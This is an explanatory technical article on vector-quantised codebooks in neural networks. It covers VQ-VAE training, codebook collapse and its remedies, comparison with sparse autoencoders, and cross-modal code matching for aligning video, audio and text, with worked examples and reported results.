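# Discrete codebooks for aligning modalities and interpreting the internal representations of neural networks

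## How a network turns continuous vectors into discrete codes

A discrete codebook is a finite list of vectors, called codes, that a neural network uses in place of the continuous vectors it computes. The network passes an input, such as an image or a sentence, through a series of layers, each of which produces a vector of numbers called an activation. Activations vary smoothly, so two photographs of the same dog give slightly different vectors, and exact repeats almost never occur. With a codebook of 512 codes, the network replaces each activation with the nearest of those 512 fixed vectors, a step called vector quantisation.

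Signal engineers used vector quantisation for compression long before deep learning, and many image and audio generators now use the discrete codes it produces. Researchers have also used codebooks to give different modalities (kinds of data, such as images, sound and text) a common vocabulary. If an image network and a sound network share a codebook, a picture of a barking dog and a recording of the bark could map to the same code, and a system trained on the pictures could then work with the recordings. Sharing a codebook does not guarantee this, since images may be assigned to some of the codes and sounds to the rest.

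The other use is to split a model's internal state into units that a person may be able to name. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) fitted a codebook to the activations of language models without changing the models' parameters. The codebook assigns each word of a text to one code, and a reader can then look for what the words that share a code have in common. Both uses rely on a method whose neural form dates from 2017.

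### The vector-quantised autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it into a smaller intermediate representation. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), that representation is a random draw from a continuous distribution. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), which builds the representation from the vectors in a codebook instead.

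The encoder, the front half of the network, turns the input x into one or more vectors z. For photographs of 128 by 128 pixels, van den Oord and colleagues used a grid of 32 by 32 vectors. The lookup compares each vector with all K codes e₁ to e_K and keeps the nearest:

k = argminⱼ ‖z − eⱼ‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared differences, coordinate by coordinate. The decoder, the back half, receives only the selected codes and rebuilds the input from them. With 512 codes, each position in the grid costs nine bits, so an image shrinks from 393,216 bits to 9,216, about 43 times fewer. The rebuilt photographs looked slightly blurrier than the originals.

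Take a codebook of three codes in two dimensions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and suppose the encoder outputs (0.9, 0.2). The squared distances are

- to (1, 0): 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05
- to (0, 1): 0.9² + 0.8² = 1.45
- to (−1, 0): 1.9² + 0.2² = 3.65

and the network picks (1, 0). It would also have picked (1, 0) for (0.6, 0.5), which lies much closer to the boundary with (0, 1). The region of vectors that share a nearest code is that code's cell. The decoder cannot tell apart two vectors from the same cell, and this is both the loss of information and the point of the exercise.

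#### The loss

Training lowers a single number, the loss, by small adjustments to the parameters. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs*, a survey of quantisation methods, write the VQ-VAE loss as

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖sg[z] − e‖² + β‖z − sg[e]‖²

Here x̂ is the rebuilt input, e is the selected code, and sg ("stop-gradient") marks a quantity that the training step treats as constant. The reconstruction term ‖x − x̂‖² trains the decoder and the encoder. The codebook term moves the selected code towards the encoder's output without changing the encoder. The commitment term has the same value before weighting, but it moves the encoder's output towards the code instead. Without it, the encoder's outputs could grow without limit whenever the codes train more slowly than the encoder. Van den Oord and colleagues set the weight β to 0.25 and found that results barely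 changed for values between 0.1 and 2.0. In the worked example, the codebook term is 0.05 and the weighted commitment term is 0.0125.

#### The straight-through gradient

A training step needs the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. A small change in z usually leaves the nearest code the same, so the decoder's input does not change, but that input jumps when z crosses a cell boundary. The slope of the lookup is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the boundaries, so no useful gradient reaches the encoder.

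Van den Oord and colleagues get round this by ignoring the lookup on the backward pass only. They copy the gradient at the decoder's input, unaltered, to the encoder's output. Suppose that in the example the gradient at (1, 0) is (0.5, −1), meaning that a smaller first coordinate and a larger second one would reduce the loss. The encoder receives the same gradient, although its own output was (0.9, 0.2). If each step subtracts a tenth of this gradient from that output, and the commitment term plays no part, the output moves to (0.85, 0.3), then (0.8, 0.4), and reaches (0.65, 0.7) at the fifth step. That point is nearer to (0, 1) than to (1, 0), so the selected code changes.

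The copied gradient is an approximation, which *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes as biased for the encoder but still effective. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error by the distance between the vector and its code, multiplied by a measure of how sharply the loss curves near the code. A codebook that fits the activations badly therefore discards more information and also gives the encoder a worse training signal.

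#### The moving-average update

Because the copied gradient bypasses the codes, they learn nothing from the reconstruction term. The codebook term exists to train them, and a running average can do the same job. For each code, the network keeps a count N of how many vectors have recently selected it and a sum m of those vectors. After a batch in which n vectors select the code, the update is

N ← γN + (1 − γ)n

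m ← γm + (1 − γ)(sum of the n vectors)

e = m / N

The decay γ sets how slowly earlier values lose weight in the moving average. Van den Oord and colleagues describe this version in an appendix, with γ = 0.99, but used the codebook loss term in their experiments. Yu and colleagues used the moving average with the same decay for their language-model codebook.

Suppose the code (1, 0) starts with a count of 1 and a sum of (1, 0), and (0.9, 0.2) is the only vector that selects it. The count stays at 0.99 + 0.01 = 1. The sum becomes 0.99 × (1, 0) + 0.01 × (0.9, 0.2) = (0.999, 0.002), so the code moves to that point. If the same vector selected the code at every step, the code would move one per cent of the remaining distance towards it each time and be near (0.937, 0.127) after a hundred steps.

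The procedure is an online form of k-means, the standard clustering method that places each centre at the average of the points nearest to it. *Beyond Stationarity* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) proves that nearest-code updates of this type converge to a k-means solution if the step sizes shrink suitably and the vectors come from a fixed distribution. During VQ-VAE training, however, the distribution changes, which causes problems.

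#### What the first codes held

On small photographs, replacing continuous vectors with discrete codes made the model only slightly less efficient at describing an image. The VQ-VAE needed 4.67 bits per colour value, compared with 4.51 for a continuous VAE of the same architecture. VIMCO, an earlier way of training discrete representations, needed 5.14.

The speech experiments are more relevant to meaning. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a VQ-VAE on raw audio without transcripts and gave the decoder the speaker's identity separately. When they encoded one person's sentence and decoded it with another person's identity, the voice changed but the words stayed the same. In another test, they used 128 codes at 25 codes per second. They used phoneme (speech sound) labels only after training, to match each code to the phoneme that most often accompanied it. This method gave the correct phoneme,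 out of 41, at 49.3% of positions, compared with 7.2% for always guessing the most common phoneme. The result is good early evidence that codes can correspond to units people already name, although the method still gave the wrong phoneme at about half of the positions. Some of these errors may come from the matching method, because the network can make a code's meaning depend on the codes before it, and assigning each code a single phoneme ignores that context.

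### Codebook collapse

In the worked example, two codes attracted no vectors. One of them, (0, 1), starts with a count of 1 and ends the step with a count of 0.99 and a sum of (0, 0.99). The updated code is the sum divided by the count, which is still (0, 1), so an unselected code does not move. If the encoder's outputs never come near it, it stays there for the rest of training, and practitioners call it a dead code. Codebook collapse is the state in which most codes are dead. The 2026 paper *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* describes collapse as a longstanding difficulty that large codebooks can make worse.

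Utilisation and perplexity measure how much of the codebook is in use. Utilisation is the share of codes that at least one vector selects. Perplexity is exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ), where pₖ is the share of vectors that select code k, and it gives an effective number of codes in use. In a codebook of four codes, perplexity is 4 if a quarter of the vectors select each code. If 97% select one code and 1% select each of the other three, utilisation is still 100%, but perplexity falls to about 1.2.

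Fang and colleagues measured both on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 256 codes per image.

| Method | Used, of 16,384 codes | Perplexity | Used, of 100,000 codes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VQ-VAE | 2.5% | 361 | 0.4% | 337 |
| Moving average | 14.5% | 1,862 | 3.0% | 2,170 |
| Online clustering with restarts | 22.2% | 1,466 | 4.1% | 1,710 |
| Distribution matching (Fang and colleagues) | 100% | 15,539 | 100% | 93,265 |

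The plain VQ-VAE uses roughly 400 codes whether its codebook contains 16,384 or 100,000. Bringing the unused codes into use reduces reconstruction error, but only modestly. With a codebook of 16,384, the error falls from 0.0294 to 0.0242, about 18%, while the number of codes in use rises fortyfold. These results come from the researchers who proposed the new method, and they ran the competing methods themselves.

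#### Why codes die

Lu and colleagues attribute collapse to changes in the encoder during training. Suppose a batch contains one image. The training step adjusts the encoder's parameters and moves only the code that the image selected. The new parameters also change the encoder's output for every other image, but the codes those images had selected stay where they were. Another image's vector may now fall into a neighbouring code's cell, leaving its old code unused if no other vector selected it. If this explanation is right, larger batches should help, because more codes move at each step. Larger batches did give better reconstructions in the group's tests on celebrity portraits with a 64-code VQ-VAE. This result fits the explanation but doesn't settle it, because larger batches also make training steadier in general.

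Fang and colleagues describe the same failure as a mismatch between the distributions of activations and codes. In a synthetic test, they drew activations from one disk and codes from another of equal size, then moved the disks together. Utilisation rose from 2% to 100%, and the average squared error fell from 1.19 to 0.05. They also prove that, as the data and the codebook grow, randomly drawn codes reach both full utilisation and vanishing error only when the two distributions cover the same region. This is compatible with the encoder-drift account, since drift can move the activations away from the codes.

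A third diagnosis, from *VAEVQ* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), is that ordinary autoencoders scatter their activations in sparse, disconnected clusters, so many codes are never matched to an activation. *VAEVQ* instead quantises samples from a VAE, whose training pushes activations towards a smooth, bell-shaped distribution, and adds a loss term that pushes the codes towards the same distribution.

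#### Remedies

The oldest remedy is to restart dead codes. Reyhanian and Wiskott (2026), in *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?*, count how often each code is assigned a vector over ten batches, and reset any code whose count stays below a threshold (two worked best) to an average of recent encoder outputs. Methods differ on where to put a restarted code. *DiVeQ* (2025) puts it where many vectors share one code, on the grounds that a split there lowers the average error most. Yu and colleagues put it on the vectors that existing codes represent worst. Splitting the crowded codes is the natural choice for compression. Someone who wants to use codes as names for things may care more about the rare vectors that no existing code represents well, though neither paper compares the two policies for that purpose.

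Better initialisation is meant to prevent the mismatch between codes and activations. Many implementations draw the first codes at random from a bell curve around zero, far from where the activations may lie. Reyhanian and Wiskott instead use the encoder's outputs for random training images as the first codes. Yu and colleagues start with the output farthest from the average, then repeatedly add the output farthest from the codes already chosen, which spreads codes into sparse regions as well as dense ones.

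Shorter code vectors also help keep more of the codebook in use. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, one common design used 34% of its largest codebook when codes had three dimensions and almost none when they had 64. Reyhanian and Wiskott cut the dimension from 64 to 16, which made room for more codes. On ImageNet, initialisation from data, restarts and shorter codes each lowered the error and raised perplexity. With all three, a single codebook nearly matched a two-level system of the same capacity, so part of the advantage that earlier work credited to hierarchy may have come from better-used codebooks.

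An entropy term directly encourages even use of the codes. It averages each code's probability over a batch and adds a penalty when the average concentrates on a few codes. Li and colleagues list several methods of this type. The term needs probabilities because counts of the selected codes have no gradient. When the codes are meant to capture meaning, pressure towards even use may split a frequent concept into arbitrary pieces, because real concepts are not equally common.

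Other remedies move the unselected codes along with the selected ones. Lu and colleagues propose two methods. One pulls every code towards the current vector, with a strength that decreases with distance. The other passes the whole codebook through a small trainable network, so that adjusting the network shifts all the codes. Fang and colleagues add a loss term that compares the mean and spread of the codes with those of the activations, and adjusts only the codes. By their timings, this term makes the quantisation step about 60% slower with 16,384 codes and 18% slower with 100,000.

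A codebook can use all of its codes and still have them poorly placed. Fang and colleagues found that the moving average used 14.5% of its codes, while Lu and colleagues found that it used all of them. The two groups used different images and codebook sizes, and Lu and colleagues began from k-means centres, which may explain much of the gap. But their moving-average codebook reconstructed images worse than their own two methods did. They scored reconstructions by rFID, which compares the statistics of original and rebuilt images and is better when lower. At the largest codebook size, with 64-dimensional codes, the moving average scored 19.39 and their two methods scored 14.01 and 13.70. With 64 codes, it scored 159.21 against about 23. All of these codebooks used every code. None of these measurements tests whether a person can say what a code stands for.

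A network can also use fixed codes instead of learning them. Finite scalar quantisation squashes each coordinate into a bounded range and rounds it to one of a few fixed values. With three values per coordinate, (0.9, 0.2) rounds to (1, 0), one of nine points on a fixed grid. The codes cannot drift, which removes the usual mechanism of collapse. In an ImageNet comparison that Li and colleagues reproduce, this method scored an rFID of 1.067, against 1.228 for VQGAN, a popular learned-codebook model, and 2.444 for a cruder scheme that keeps only the sign of each coordinate. The drawback for interpretation is that the codes cannot move to the centres of natural clusters, so the encoder has to map the clusters to the grid points.

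### Soft assignment and several codebooks

Soft assignment describes a vector by a probability for each code. A common method computes exp(−distance²/τ) for every code and rescales the results to sum to one. Lowering the temperature τ concentrates the probability on the nearest code. At τ = 1, the vector (0.9, 0.2) gets probabilities of about 0.78, 0.19 and 0.02 for the codes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). At τ = 0.1, (1, 0) gets more than 0.999. Because the probabilities change smoothly with the vector, ordinary gradients pass through them and reach every code. The Gumbel-softmax, a widely used variant, adds random noise to the scores and lowers the temperature during training until one code gets nearly all the weight.

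When van den Oord and colleagues tried to train from scratch with a softened lookup, which mixes codes according to their probabilities instead of choosing one, the decoder recovered the original vector from the mixture, and no real quantisation took place. The exact probabilities can carry almost as much detail as the vector itself, so a network with a soft codebook may still rely on continuous values even though the codebook has a finite number of codes.

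A network can combine several codebooks. Product quantisation cuts a vector into M pieces and gives each piece its own codebook of K codes, which allows K^M combinations. Eight codebooks of 256 codes store only 2,048 short vectors but can express 2⁶⁴ combinations. Residual quantisation quantises the whole vector, subtracts the chosen code, and quantises what remains with a second codebook. In the worked example, (0.9, 0.2) minus (1, 0) leaves (−0.1, 0.2). If the second codebook holds (0, 0.2) and (0, −0.2), the network picks (0, 0.2). The two chosen codes sum to (1, 0.2), and the squared error falls from 0.05 to 0.01.

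Li and colleagues report that, with 64 bits each, residual quantisation ranked the true nearest neighbour first in 25.9% of searches through a standard set of image descriptors, compared with 22.4% for product quantisation. Using several codebooks also reduces collapse, though each one can still collapse. But it makes the codes harder to interpret, because a code from the second residual stage represents a correction, and the same correction may follow many different first codes.

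### Sparse autoencoders

The main alternative to a codebook for taking apart a model's activations is the sparse autoencoder. It rewrites an activation a as a weighted sum of learned directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector and the weights f are usually zero or positive. The list of directions typically runs to thousands, but training either penalises the weights or caps how many may differ from zero, so that only a few directions take part for any one input. Researchers then try to name each direction from the inputs that give it a large weight.

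A sparse autoencoder whose directions include (1, 0) and (0, 1) can represent (0.9, 0.2) exactly, as 0.9 times the first plus 0.2 times the second. The three-code codebook returns only (1, 0) and discards the remainder. Someone interpreting the codebook therefore has one code to consider, while someone interpreting the sparse autoencoder has to judge which directions matter and what their strengths mean. But the codebook may assign a single code to an activation that mixes two ideas.

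### What "without paired labels" can mean

Papers on shared codebooks often claim to align modalities without paired labels. That phrase covers three situations that differ considerably in what links the two modalities during training.

In the mildest case, the recordings are paired but have no concept labels. For example, a video of a barking dog supplies frames and a soundtrack from the same moment, but no annotator has labeled either one "dog". Training can encourage the network to select similar codes for the frames and soundtrack of each clip. The pairing provides a lot of supervision even without labels, because it matches each image with its sound.

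Some datasets have class labels but no pairs. For example, one archive might hold photographs labeled "dog", "train" and "rain", and another might hold sound recordings with the same labels, but no photograph is matched to a particular recording. A method can require that dog photographs and dog recordings, as groups, use the same codes. It can't learn from this data which dog made which bark, and any distinction finer than the class labels must come from another source.

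A method that aligns two collections without pairs or labels can use only the structure within each collection: which items resemble one another, how common each kind is, and which tend to occur together. *Language Quantized AutoEncoders* (Liu, Yan and Abbeel, 2023) worked under this condition. It trained an image autoencoder on photographs without captions or class labels, using as its fixed codebook the word vectors of RoBERTa, a language model already trained on text. The later classification tests did show the system a few labelled images.

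That structure may not determine a unique matching. If two clusters of images are equally common and equally far from everything else, a matching that swaps their codes fits the data as well as the correct one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that unsupervised matching can have several solutions and that even an optimal one may disagree with human labels, so the codes may not be readable. Success with paired clips is therefore no evidence that a method would work on unpaired archives, and evaluating a claim of alignment "without labels" requires checking whether the data included pairs.

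## Matching code use across paired recordings

The mildest of these conditions, paired recordings without concept labels, is enough for a training objective that designers of shared codebooks still use. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021) introduced this objective as cross-modal code matching in *Cross-Modal Discrete Representation Learning*. They trained on three collections: MSR-VTT, which pairs short videos with written captions; S-MiT, which pairs three-second videos with spoken descriptions; and Places, which pairs photographs with spoken descriptions. Because the audio in S-MiT and Places is a person describing the picture rather than the sound of the scene, a clip of someone juggling is likely to come with the spoken word "juggling", a stronger link than a soundtrack would usually give.

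The method starts with an ordinary retrieval model that has a separate encoder for each modality. Each encoder turns a recording into a sequence of activations, one for each image patch or slice of sound, then summarises the sequence in a single vector. Training raises the similarity between the vectors of matching pairs and lowers it for mismatched pairs. The model can then rank videos by how similar their vectors are to that of a spoken description.

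Liu and colleagues add a second path through a codebook of 1,024 codes. This path replaces each activation with the nearest code, summarises the codes, and adds the result to the continuous summary:

z = f_high(H) + f_code(H̄)

H is the sequence of activations and H̄ is the sequence of codes that replace them. The straight-through gradient and the moving-average update work as in a VQ-VAE, but there is no decoder, so training does not require the codes to reconstruct the input.

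### Why one codebook becomes two

The encoders for different modalities place their activations in different regions, and the codes tend to end up in those same regions. Suppose the video encoder outputs (3, 1) for dogs and (3, −1) for trains, while the audio encoder outputs (−3, 1) for dogs and (−3, −1) for trains. The first coordinate depends only on the modality, and the second represents the meaning. If the codebook has two codes, placing them at (3, 0) and (−3, 0) gives the lowest error, with every vector at a squared distance of 1 from its nearest code. Codes at (0, 1) and (0, −1) would represent "dog" and "train", but the squared distance would be 9. A codebook trained only to lie close to the activations is therefore likely to end up with one code for video and one for audio.

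Real activations from different modalities differ by more than a fixed offset. Liu and colleagues normalised each modality's vectors separately, which would remove the offset in this example, but the codebook still split by modality. The retrieval loss does not prevent this split, because each modality has its own f_code layer and the model can learn to turn video codes and audio codes into matching summaries even when the two modalities share no codes.

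To show how the codes divided by modality, the group trained a version without code matching and marked each code that got more than 90% of its use from one modality. In this version, the code a vector received depended on its modality instead of the action in the clip, and the link between codes and action labels disappeared. The group presented this evidence in plots and did not report a count of how many codes the two modalities still shared.

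### Comparing recordings by the codes they use

Code matching trains the encoders so that paired recordings use similar codes from the codebook. The hard lookup has no useful gradient, so the comparison uses soft assignment, based on unsquared distances and a temperature of 1. Suppose the codebook has two codes and a video has two frames. The first frame lies at distances of 1.0 and 3.2 from the codes, which gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The second lies at 1.0 and 1.85, which gives 0.7 and 0.3. The average over the recording is (0.8, 0.2). The hard lookup would choose the first code for both frames, so the average is a smoothed version of the actual code counts.

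Averaging also discards order and position. This matters little for spoken descriptions, since a speaker may mention the juggler at any point, whatever the video shows at that moment. It matters more for a soundtrack, which follows its video moment by moment. *Open-set Cross Modal Generalization via Multimodal Unified Representation* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) counts code matching among the methods that mainly align whole samples. The paper's own loss also matches each time step in one modality with the same time step in the other, and treats the clip's other time steps as mismatches. This loss operates on the continuous activations, before the codebook lookup.

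The code similarity of two recordings with average distributions p and q is their negative symmetric cross entropy:

S(p, q) = Σᵥ pᵥ log qᵥ + Σᵥ qᵥ log pᵥ

The score is never above zero, and higher means more alike. If the video has (0.8, 0.2) and its spoken description has (0.7, 0.3), the score is

0.8 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.3 + 0.7 log 0.8 + 0.3 log 0.2 ≈ −1.17

A description of some other video, with (0.2, 0.8), scores about −2.66 against the same clip.

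The loss compares the true partner's score with the scores of all the candidates in a batch of N pairs:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp S(xᵢᴬ, xᵢᴮ) / Σⱼ exp S(xᵢᴬ, xⱼᴮ) ]

Here xᵢᴬ and xᵢᴮ are the two halves of pair i, and j runs over the whole batch. With the one wrong partner above, the fraction for this video is about 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If both descriptions had scored the same, the fraction would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. Training can lower the loss by making code use more similar between true partners or less similar between wrong ones. The full objective is the retrieval loss plus 0.1 times this loss.

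The cross-entropy score increases with how concentrated the code distributions are, as well as with how closely they agree. Two recordings that both have the distribution (0.5, 0.5) score −1.39, which is worse than the imperfect match in the example, while two recordings that both put all their weight on the same code score 0, the maximum.

### Why the loss needs wrong partners

If training rewarded only agreement between true partners, an encoder could maximise the reward by sending every recording to the same code. The conference version of *Cross-Modal Discrete Representation Learning* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2022) reports that minimising the cross entropy of true pairs alone did collapse the codebook. With the Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergences, two other measures of how far apart distributions are, every recording spread its weight evenly over all the codes, which is equally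 uninformative. Liu, Jin and colleagues suggest that both divergences contain a term that favours spreading out.

Other experiments tried to make the modalities indistinguishable. In adversarial training, a classifier learns to tell video from audio while the encoders learn to make it fail. Applied to the activations, this training led the encoders to produce the same vector for every input. Applied to the code distributions, it left only one code in the codebook active. Pushing both modalities towards the same preset distribution led to similar collapses. An encoder can satisfy all of these objectives while ignoring its input.

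A model can't minimize the contrastive loss by giving every recording the same code distribution. In a batch of 256 (the baseline's batch size on Places), every candidate would then score the same, and the loss would be log 256, about 5.55, the level of random guessing. The researchers also restarted any code that no vector had selected for 100 consecutive steps, by copying a randomly chosen active code. Even so, only 746 of the 1,024 codes appeared when the trained model processed S-MiT's development set.

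### Retrieval with and without the codebook

Liu and colleagues tested whether the second path helps the model find a query's true partner among 1,000 candidates. Recall at 1 is the percentage of queries for which the model ranks the true partner first, so random guessing would score 0.1%.

| Collection | Query and target | Baseline | With codebook and matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT | text to video | 42.6 | 43.4 |
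| MSR-VTT | video to text | 43.0 | 42.5 |
| S-MiT | speech to video | 30.2 | 34.3 |
| S-MiT | video to speech | 29.7 | 34.0 |
| Places | speech to image | 43.8 | 46.5 |
| Places | image to speech | 40.4 | 45.4 |

The gains on the two speech collections range from 2.7 to 5.0 points. On MSR-VTT, there was a small gain in one direction and a small loss in the other, although the average rank of the correct partner improved slightly in both. The MSR-VTT encoders came from CLIP, a model already trained to match images with text, and the group kept them fixed, which may have left the codebook little to add. On S-MiT, the earlier published system scored 32.1 and 32.3, better than the group's own baseline, so the gain over previous work is about two points.

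### What the codes stand for

The group examined the S-MiT codes using labels that were not used in this training. Each of the 10,000 videos in the development set has one of 332 action labels. The model represents each video with 27 codes, one for each position in a three-by-three grid in each of three frames, and all 27 are given the video's label. A code's precision is the percentage of its appearances that are in videos with its most common label. For the audio, the group used speech-recognition software to identify the words, then matched each code to the word with the highest F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of a word's occurrences where the code appears. Precision alone would have favoured very common words.

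| Code | Best action label | Precision (%) | Best spoken word | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | juggling | 97.5 | juggling | 36.7 |
| 349 | flossing | 96.0 | floss | 15.8 |
| 664 | dunking | 58.0 | basketball | 11.0 |
| 36 | singing | 11.5 | microphone | 24.7 |
| 732 | smelling | 7.5 | flowers | 36.6 |
| 542 | baking | 6.5 | cupcake | 9.2 |
| 733 | discussing | 6.5 | men | 7.3 |
| 104 | injecting | 6.5 | beard | 2.6 |

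When code 201, the most prominent example, appears in a video, the label is "juggling" 97.5% of the time, and "juggling" is also the word that best fits the code in speech. The group could also highlight the part of the frame and the moment in the sentence that the model had assigned to the code. But an F1 of 36.7 means that the code's precision or its recall for the word, or both, is no higher than 36.7%, so the code does not reliably detect the spoken word. Part of the shortfall arises because the analysis counts "juggles" as a different word and because code 191 also stands for juggling, with a precision of 90.2%.

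Most codes are far less precise than code 201. Of the 746 in the full table, 46 have a precision of at least 50%, half are at 14.2% or lower, and 215 are below 10%, with the lowest at 6.5%. Liu and colleagues cite code 542, which pairs "baking" with "cupcake", as a sign that even the weakest codes capture some relation between sight and speech. The codes near it in the table are less convincing, with code 733 pairing "discussing" with "men" and code 104 pairing "injecting" with "beard".

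Action precision is a rough measure that can score codes too low or too high. It scores codes for objects or backgrounds too low because the labels name only actions and apply to the whole clip. Code 732 has a precision of 7.5%, yet its F1 for "flowers" almost equals code 201's for "juggling", and code 36 plausibly stands for microphones. A person might name both correctly. Scores can be too high because the analysis picks the best of 332 labels for each code and scores it on the same clips, which favours rare codes. The analysis also doesn't compare the results with how common each label is. "Autographing", "paddling" and "leaping" are the best labels for a large share of the weak codes, alongside words such as "people", "green" and "two", but this may only mean that many clips have those labels. The five most precise codes are also rare, appearing between 25 and 147 times each in a set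 whose videos alone fill 270,000 code positions.

Precision also doesn't measure how often the action occurs without the code. Surfing has at least four codes (145, 766, 593 and 774, with precisions from 69.2% to 95.6%), so the absence of any one of them is weak evidence that nobody is surfing. The contrastive loss may contribute to splitting an action across several codes. The first round of training on S-MiT used batches of 2,048 pairs, which would hold about six clips of each action if all 332 were equally common. For each surfing clip, the loss treats the other five or so as wrong partners and pushes their code use apart.

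The method is also not entirely free of labels, because the video encoder had already learned from ImageNet and from M-MiT, a collection of videos with human action labels. Some of the fit between codes and action names may therefore come from labels used in that earlier training. A test with a video encoder that had never seen labels would show how much, but the paper doesn't include one.

### How much the codes carry

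The same group removed parts of the system one at a time on Places. The scores below average the two directions of retrieval.

| Version | Recall at 1 | Average rank of true partner |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 46.0 | 11.3 |
| Without code matching | 45.2 | 12.8 |
| Without quantisation or code matching | 45.7 | 12.6 |
| Without the continuous path | 29.0 | 19.4 |
| Without starting from the trained baseline | 41.6 | 16.0 |
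| Baseline | 42.1 | 13.4 |

Using only the codes, the model still ranks the right partner first for 29.0% of queries, about 290 times the rate expected by chance. The codes clearly capture much of what an image and its description share, but the model loses more than a third of the full system's successes. Missing detail is a likelier reason for this loss than limited capacity, since each image gets 49 ten-bit codes, or 490 bits, and picking one item out of a thousand takes only about ten bits. The codes may record broad content, such as a beach or a crowd, but miss the details that separate one beach from another. Averaging the codes may also lose some of that detail.

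The codes matter much less in the full system, which includes the continuous path. Removing code matching lowers recall at 1 by 0.8 points, but removing the lookup as well brings it back up to 45.7, so 3.6 of the 3.9 points gained over the baseline remain without any codes. The other 0.3 points are hard to tell from chance, since halving or doubling the codebook also changed recall at 1 by 0.1 or 0.2. Most of the improvement on Places must therefore come from the additional path and the additional training, which began from the finished baseline. The codes matter more for average rank, where 1.3 of the 2.1 places gained depend on them.

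Code matching thus changes what the codes mean far more than it changes retrieval. Without it, the codebook splits by modality and the codes lose their link to actions, but recall at 1 barely changes. A good retrieval score is therefore poor evidence that two modalities share codes, and supporting that claim requires inspecting the codes directly. Even perfectly readable codes would only partly explain the model's ranking, because the final score adds the code summary to a continuous summary that can achieve most of the retrieval performance alone.

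Sharing a codebook seems to matter more in some later systems. *CodeBind* (Chen, Li and Han, 2026) keeps code matching as one of eight training terms and also gives each modality some codes of its own. Replacing the shared codebook with separate ones lowered accuracy from 97.2% to 90.3% on a set of thermal images and from 59.3% to 56.1% on one set of indoor depth scans, but left it at 45.7% on another. The comparison tests the shared codebook as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from code matching.

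## Separating shared content from what only one modality contains

Content that appears in only one half of a pair makes it harder to match codes. A soundtrack records a dog's bark but not the colour of its coat, and a caption may mention neither. Suppose a video encoder uses its first coordinate for the object (1 for a dog, −1 for a train) and its second for colour (2 for brown, −2 for white). As with the split by modality, the codes capture the larger difference, which here is colour. Two codes fit such clips best at (0, 2) and (0, −2), which mean "brown" and "white". The audio encoder places a bark at (1, 0), which is equally far from both codes.

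A matching loss pushes the encoder to drop the colour, but if it does, no later task can use the colour. Several later systems instead compute two vectors for each modality, one for content it shares with the other modalities and one for the rest, and look up only the first in the common codebook. In the example, the shared vector would hold only the object, and codes at 1 and −1 would suit video and sound equally well.

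### Two encoders for each modality

*Achieving Cross Modal Generalization with Multimodal Unified Representation* (Xia, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a system for recordings whose content only partly overlaps across modalities. Later papers call it DCID, after its main component, dual cross-modal information disentangling. Each modality has a shared encoder, which produces z, and a specific encoder, which produces z̄. The network replaces z with the nearest code from a codebook common to all modalities and leaves z̄ continuous. A decoder then rebuilds the input features from the code and z̄, so details found in only one modality, such as the colour of a coat, can reach the decoder without taking up any codes.

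Training for reconstruction alone doesn't determine how content is divided between z and z̄, since z̄ could carry all of it and the codes could carry no information. DCID therefore controls mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Training lowers the mutual information between z and z̄ within each modality and raises it between the shared vectors z of different modalities.

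To lower it, the system uses an estimate called CLUB. A helper network q learns to predict the specific vector of a clip from its shared vector, and the estimate is

I ≈ mean of log q(z̄ᵢ | zᵢ) − mean of log q(z̄ⱼ | zᵢ)

where the second mean combines each shared vector with specific vectors from the whole batch. Xia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Cross-Modal Generalization*, describe training as alternating between the helper and the main network. Suppose z̄ takes one of two equally common values and the helper correctly gives the right one a probability of 0.9. The first mean is log 0.9, or −0.11, the second is the average of log 0.9 and log 0.1, or −1.20, and the estimate is about 1.10. The true mutual information is 0.37. The estimate is thus an upper bound when the helper is accurate. If z contains no information about z̄, the helper can do no better than 0.5 and the estimate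 is zero. A helper too weak to find a real connection also gives zero, so a low estimate doesn't prove that the split worked.

To raise mutual information across modalities, DCID uses a prediction task. A small recurrent network summarises the shared vectors of modality a up to time t in a context vector c. A learned matrix Wₖ then helps pick out the shared vector of modality b that occurs k steps later from a set of distractors:

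L = −(1/K) Σₖ log [ exp(zᵇₜ₊ₖ Wₖ cᵃₜ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵇⱼ Wₖ cᵃₜ) ]

Here K is the number of future steps, and the same loss applies with a and b exchanged. A dog opening its mouth helps predict a bark, but its coat colour does not, so this loss does not encourage the video encoder to keep colour in z.

Vectors from both modalities also update the codes. For each video vector z, an attention step finds the relevant audio vectors from the same clip and blends them into a vector r. The code's running average then receives the midpoint of z and r instead of z alone. With z = (0.8, 0.4) and r = (0.6, 0), the code moves towards (0.7, 0.2). Audio vectors contribute in the same way, each averaged with a blend of video vectors. The training objective still includes code matching as an additional term.

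### Training on one modality and testing on another

The 2023 paper also introduced a test called cross-modal generalisation. After pretraining on paired recordings, the researchers freeze the encoders and the codebook. They train a classifier on the codes of labelled examples from one modality, such as video, then apply it unchanged to the codes of another, such as audio, for which it has seen no labels. Because the classifier receives only what has passed through the codebook, this tests the codes more strictly than retrieval with a continuous path alongside them. Huang and colleagues' open-set paper made the test even harder by including classes absent from training.

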